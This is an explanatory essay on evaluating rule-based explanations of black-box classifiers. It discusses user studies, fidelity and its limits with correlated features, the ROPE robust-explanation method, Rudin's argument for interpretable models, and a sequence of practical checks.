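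Preferences also vary in more recent work. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of presenting models for loans and fraud. Comprehension differed little between them, with at least 92% of answers correct for every format. But finance and risk professionals preferred a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, compared with 18% for AI researchers, who preferred point-based forms in 72%. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, 12 participants found rule explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that the rules came without any reasoning behind them. A decision set can't supply that reasoning because it describes only what the black box does.

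### Asking about the black box itself

A harder test is to ask people to predict what the black box will do. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did this in *Rules or Weights?* with 340 participants and neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms using six attributes. Some participants saw a decision tree that imitated the network, some the weights of a linear model, and some both. Each participant made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some without, and learned the network's label after each one.

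With the decision tree in view, participants predicted the network's label correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, they were right 63.9% of the time on both, compared with 50% for guessing. The tree helped, but these scores are well below the 94.5% in the MUSE study, where participants only had to read the explanation correctly. The tasks and participants differ too much for an exact comparison, but some drop is expected. Someone who applies set C correctly 94.5% of the time and makes mistakes at random will predict the black box's label correctly only about 82% of the time, because set C matches that label for 86% of patients.

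The weights were easier to remember. For wine, participants who had learned from weights were right 72.3% of the time with the explanation hidden. For mushrooms, rules worked better than weights when participants could see the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of rules and weights and find that neither is consistently better, so the 12 votes for MUSE over LIME don't show that rules are better in general.

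Participants then had to change one attribute so that the network would give a different label, much like the second half of the MUSE question. For wine, those with rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, against 43.6% for those with weights. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold in the tree. The network's thresholds can be elsewhere, so a participant could use the rule correctly and still fail. Those attempts would have counted as correct if answers had been graded against the explanation.

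### What a sound test would include

The participants should be people who would use the explanation, such as doctors for the depression model. Students who know what a conjunction is may read rules better than doctors, but they can't tell whether a rule is medically odd.

One group should see no explanation, only some example patients with the black box's labels. An explanation is useful only if people who see it do better than this group. Always answering "healthy" would be right for 56 of the 100 patients, and people might do better than that by using their own ideas about depression. The trials in *Rules or Weights?* that hid the explanation don't show how people do without one, because participants had already seen it.

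The test should then ask people to predict the black box's label for new patients, including some whom the explanation mislabels, some covered by conflicting rules and some covered by no rule. Grading each answer against both the explanation and the black box would distinguish mistakes in reading the rules from errors caused by the explanation's poor fidelity. The test should also ask people how sure they are, since a clear explanation can make them too confident in a black box they have misunderstood.

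To test customization, the experimenters should assign people to the customized group at random, let them choose the features themselves, and count the time this takes. They also need about 75 people per group, instead of 11, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 94.5% to 98.3%. That takes about 370 answers per group, at five per person, and more if answers from the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

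## Checking whether a high-fidelity explanation can be relied on

An explanation can be easy to read and match almost all of the classifier's labels, yet give the wrong reasons for them. Fidelity doesn't reveal this because it measures only how often the labels match.

### Same labels, different reasons

Suppose a second, simpler black box labels a patient depressed exactly when the patient smokes. At one hospital, every smoker has a chronic cough and no non-smoker does. An explanation of this black box has one rule, "if coughs = yes, then depressed", and defaults to "healthy". The table compares the black box and the explanation at this hospital and at another where smoking and coughing don't always coincide.

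| Smokes | Coughs | Black box | Explanation | Patients, first hospital | Patients, second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | depressed | depressed | 50 | 35 |
| yes | no | depressed | healthy | 0 | 15 |
| no | yes | healthy | depressed | 0 | 10 |
| no | no | healthy | healthy | 50 | 40 |
| *Fidelity* | | | | 100% | 75% |

Fidelity is perfect at the first hospital even though the black box ignores coughs. If smoking and coughing were unrelated, with 25 patients in each row, fidelity would fall to 50%.

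Testing the explanation on held-out patients from the first hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two features coincide for them too. MUSE can't avoid the problem either. At the first hospital, a rule about smoking and a rule about coughing cover the same patients, make the same errors and have one predicate each. They therefore get the same score under any weights, and the search might return either one. But a doctor who believed the rule about coughing would wrongly expect treating the cough to change the label.

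Features don't have to coincide perfectly for this to happen. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match many of the predictions. Rudin argues that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS's output, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, which may not be true.

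An explanation can also make the opposite mistake and miss a feature that the black box uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that such an explanation can still have perfect fidelity if other features carry the same information.

### How explanations of one model changed people's trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how much this matters to readers. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust a bail model enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender. Because it was itself a two-level decision set, some students could read it directly, while the others saw one of three explanations of it.

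| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes past jail time and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations differed by less than two points in fidelity, but trust ranged from 10% to 88%. The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

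The groups were small. The percentages fit 1 of 11, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 7 of 8 students, which leaves two of the 41 unaccounted for. Still, a gap as large as the one between 1 of 11 and 7 of 8 would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand studies.

Six other students could use MUSE to explore the model by features of their choice, and only one trusted the model. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of trust runs from below 1% to 64%. The students also knew what to look for, since race and gender had come first when the researchers asked them which features a bail model should leave out.

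Users can't separate coinciding features by exploring the explanation, either. If a user of the black box that relies on smoking asks for an explanation grouped by cough, it will show a perfect split between patients who cough and patients who don't.

### ROPE: fidelity in the worst case

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, introduced ROPE, a framework for explanations that remain faithful when the data change. Instead of average fidelity on the available data, ROPE considers the worst case over a set of shifts. It looks for the explanation *R* that minimizes

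max over δ in Δ of the share of cases *x* for which *R*(*x* + δ) ≠ *b*(*x* + δ).

Here *b* is the black box, δ is a shift in the inputs, and Δ is the set of shifts to guard against. Δ limits how far each feature can move and how far all of them can move in total. Because the worst single shift for all cases is hard to compute, ROPE uses the worst shift for each case separately, which may overestimate the error but never underestimates it.

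For decision sets, ROPE draws a random sample of shifts and then uses the same kind of local search as MUSE. The objective rewards coverage, penalizes disagreement and caps the number of rules. The new part is the disagreement term:

disagreement(*R*) = Σᵢ |{*x* : *x* satisfies *sᵢ*, and *b*(*x* + δ) ≠ *cᵢ* for some sampled δ}|

This formula is flawed because it checks whether the original case satisfies the rule, but not whether the shifted case still does. At the first hospital, the smoking rule and the cough rule cover the same 50 patients. A shift that changes only smoking changes all 50 labels to "healthy", so the formula counts 50 errors for each rule. It therefore doesn't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, even though ROPE's developers use this kind of feature pair to introduce the problem.

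Lakkaraju and colleagues explain that they check only the original case to keep the objective submodular. Checking the shifted case instead would also keep the objective submodular, because each rule would still add a fixed number of errors. With that change, the smoking rule would have no errors and the cough rule would have 50.

As written, the formula favors rules about cases whose labels don't change when the inputs change slightly. Such rules may hold up better on new data even if they use the wrong features. The table shows ROPE's fidelity when Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a neural network using data from one place and tested the explanation on data from another.

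| Explanation | Bail, first state | Bail, second state | School, first district | School, second district | Diabetes, first county | Diabetes, second county |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE | 75% | 59% | 66% | 51% | 79% | 61% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64% | 61% | 65% | 63% | 73% | 69% |
| ROPE, several decision sets | 82% | 77% | 73% | 71% | 84% | 78% |

MUSE lost 21% to 23% of its fidelity in the move, while the ROPE decision sets lost 3% to 7%. On the school records, MUSE's fidelity ended up barely better than chance. With three other kinds of black box, MUSE lost 14% to 25% and the ROPE decision sets lost 1% to 4%.

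A single ROPE decision set was 1 to 11 points less faithful than MUSE on the original data. Another version of ROPE divides the cases into clusters and fits a decision set to each. It was more faithful than MUSE on both the original and the shifted data, but it is harder to read because a reader must work out which cluster a patient is closest to before applying any rules.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether ROPE finds the right rules. They trained a decision set on bail records from one state, treated it as the black box, and explained it using records from another state. MUSE's explanation shared a weighted average of 4.4 rules and 11.8 features with the black box, while a single ROPE decision set shared 6.2 rules and 15.9 features. This overlap is more direct evidence about the reasons for the black box's predictions than any fidelity score. But the black box had the same form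 as the explanation, which makes the task easier, and without its total number of rules we can't tell what share ROPE recovered.

### Work since ROPE

Later researchers have applied similar ideas to other kinds of model. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a surrogate to withstand shifts in the data, then compares both its labels and its explanations with those of the original network.

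*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes maintaining a rule-based surrogate for as long as the black box is in use. The surrogate's documentation specifies when the rules don't cover a case, and each such case triggers an update. At the second hospital, this would help only if the new patients fell outside the rules. The cough rule would still cover the patients it mislabels, so they wouldn't trigger an update.

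*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for rules that describe large networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. A rule must match the network's predictions and accuracy, and must still match after the researchers disable the parts of the network that the rule doesn't mention. This directly tests whether the rule describes how the network reaches its predictions, but it requires access to the network's internals.

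### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Rudin goes further and argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so in practice explanations are always wrong somewhere. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users don't know which ones. An interpretable model's rules are the ones it actually uses to make predictions. Explaining a black box also leaves people with two models to troubleshoot.

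Rudin argues that using an interpretable model often doesn't reduce accuracy much when the data have meaningful features. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. (If people enter 1% of those inputs wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain an error.) Rudin also expects accurate simple models to exist more generally, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large collection of such models is likely to include some simple ones.

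Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organizations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

People who need an explanation of a model often can't replace it. A defendant can't make a court stop using COMPAS, and Rudin thinks only policy can overcome companies' interest in secrecy. However, secrecy can also prevent explanation, because a surrogate needs the black box's labels for many cases. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes a compromise in which a company keeps an interpretable model secret but gives people explanations that are true of part of it. On three credit and loan datasets, these explanations had a false positive rate of zero, while LIME's had rates of 3% to 20%.

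Auditors also need to study the model in use, if only to decide whether to replace it. An explanation can help them choose what to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly defends explanations of scientific models as approximations that can produce testable hypotheses. This use of explanations is compatible with much of Rudin's criticism. ProPublica's linear model gave a good reason to investigate whether COMPAS used race, but didn't settle the question. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

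The third reply is that black boxes are sometimes more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, discuss the view that putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". Whether there is a real sacrifice depends on the data and on which interpretable models people try:

- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. On one dataset it was still slightly less accurate than two standard black boxes.
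- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of training labels, with visible weights. Accuracy stayed within 0.2% of the original on 55 datasets, but a network still determines the weights.
- Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. A black box that beats one interpretable model may therefore not beat the next.

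*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can be useful without reproducing the black box's reasoning. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when heat maps accompanied the black box's output. It also points out that we rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments. But heat maps of single images are very different from decision sets, so the study doesn't show that global rules would help doctors too.

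IDS and MUSE can produce either a classifier or an explanation of one, depending on whether they learn from true labels or a black box's predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani, for example, used the MUSE framework to build their bail model. A team can start by training a decision set on the true labels and comparing its accuracy with the black box's. If the two are close, the team can use the decision set instead and doesn't need to explain the black box.

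An explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can still predict actual outcomes less accurately than an equally simple model trained directly on those outcomes, so it is a poor substitute for training one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its output. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs accounted for 78%.

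### The checks in order

If a team does keep the black box, it should begin with fidelity on held-out cases, overall and for each group, and compare it with a simple baseline. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines a score for this:

skill = 1 − (explanation's disagreement with the black box) / (baseline's disagreement with the black box)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative skill means the explanation does worse than the baseline. Set C mislabels 14 of the 100 patients, and calling everyone healthy mislabels 44, so its skill is 0.68. For the ten older patients who neither smoke nor exercise, set C mislabels six, while calling all ten depressed mislabels four, so its skill there is −0.5.

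Burger tested surrogates for individual predictions on which a neural network was nearly undecided. Their average skill was 0.74 across the wider neighborhood but only 0.26 close to the case being explained. A decision set could have the same weakness, and checking fidelity separately for cases close to a change of label would help reveal it.

The second check is to refit the explanation on resampled data. The team draws many new samples from the original cases, repeats the whole process on each, and counts how often each rule returns. *MOSS* (2025) describes keeping only the rules that recur often enough. Small differences in cut points can make the same rule look new each time. SIRUS, a method that *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) uses as a surrogate, reduces this problem by allowing only a fixed set of cut points. Before resampling, the team can run the search several times on the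 same data to see how much of the variation comes from the search itself.

The best-scoring rule set can change with the sample of patients. With equal weights, the best four-rule explanation for the 100 patients scores only one point more than the two-rule one. If we draw 100 times from these patients at random with replacement, the two-rule explanation scores higher about 31% of the time. Fidelity alone may not reveal this instability. In Burger's tests on census data, changing how the method sampled cases changed the explanations without a comparable change in fidelity.

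Rudin sees instability in interpretable models as an advantage, since experts can choose the most sensible of several equally accurate models. This advantage doesn't apply to explanations, because the black box uses particular features whatever the experts prefer. A stable explanation can also be wrong. If the search always breaks ties alphabetically, it will choose "coughs" over "smokes" every time, whichever one the black box uses.

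Next, the team should measure fidelity on shifted data, such as records from another hospital or a later year. Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear surrogate on housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but only 29% in the lowest-income tenth. If the team has no shifted data, it can check the cases in its own data where two correlated features disagree. The cough rule is wrong about all 25 such cases at the second hospital.

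The fourth check is to run the same method on a model whose workings the team knows and see whether the explanation recovers the right features. The team should train this model on the same features as the black box so that the correlations are realistic. Agreement between explanation methods can't replace this check. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP, a popular method for scoring features, gave very similar results on artificial data, but those results were the furthest from the known truth. Passing this check shows that the method can work, but it could still have failed on the black box.

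The last check is to change a suspect feature and query the black box again. For the smoking black box, changing "coughs" leaves all 100 labels the same, while changing "smokes" reverses every one. Dembinsky and colleagues describe testing a whole rule in a similar way, by changing a case it covers so that the rule no longer applies and seeing whether the black box's prediction changes.

The altered cases have to be realistic. In Burger's census experiment, about 73% of randomly generated records broke physical constraints, for instance by having negative capital gains, and preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Changing one feature at a time can also miss features the black box uses. If it labels patients depressed when they smoke or cough, removing either feature from a coughing smoker doesn't change the label, so the team should also change both together.

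This check can't rule out discrimination. A bail model might ignore race but use postal codes that largely reveal it. Changing race alone would then leave every label the same, so the team also needs to compare how often the black box gives each label to each racial group.
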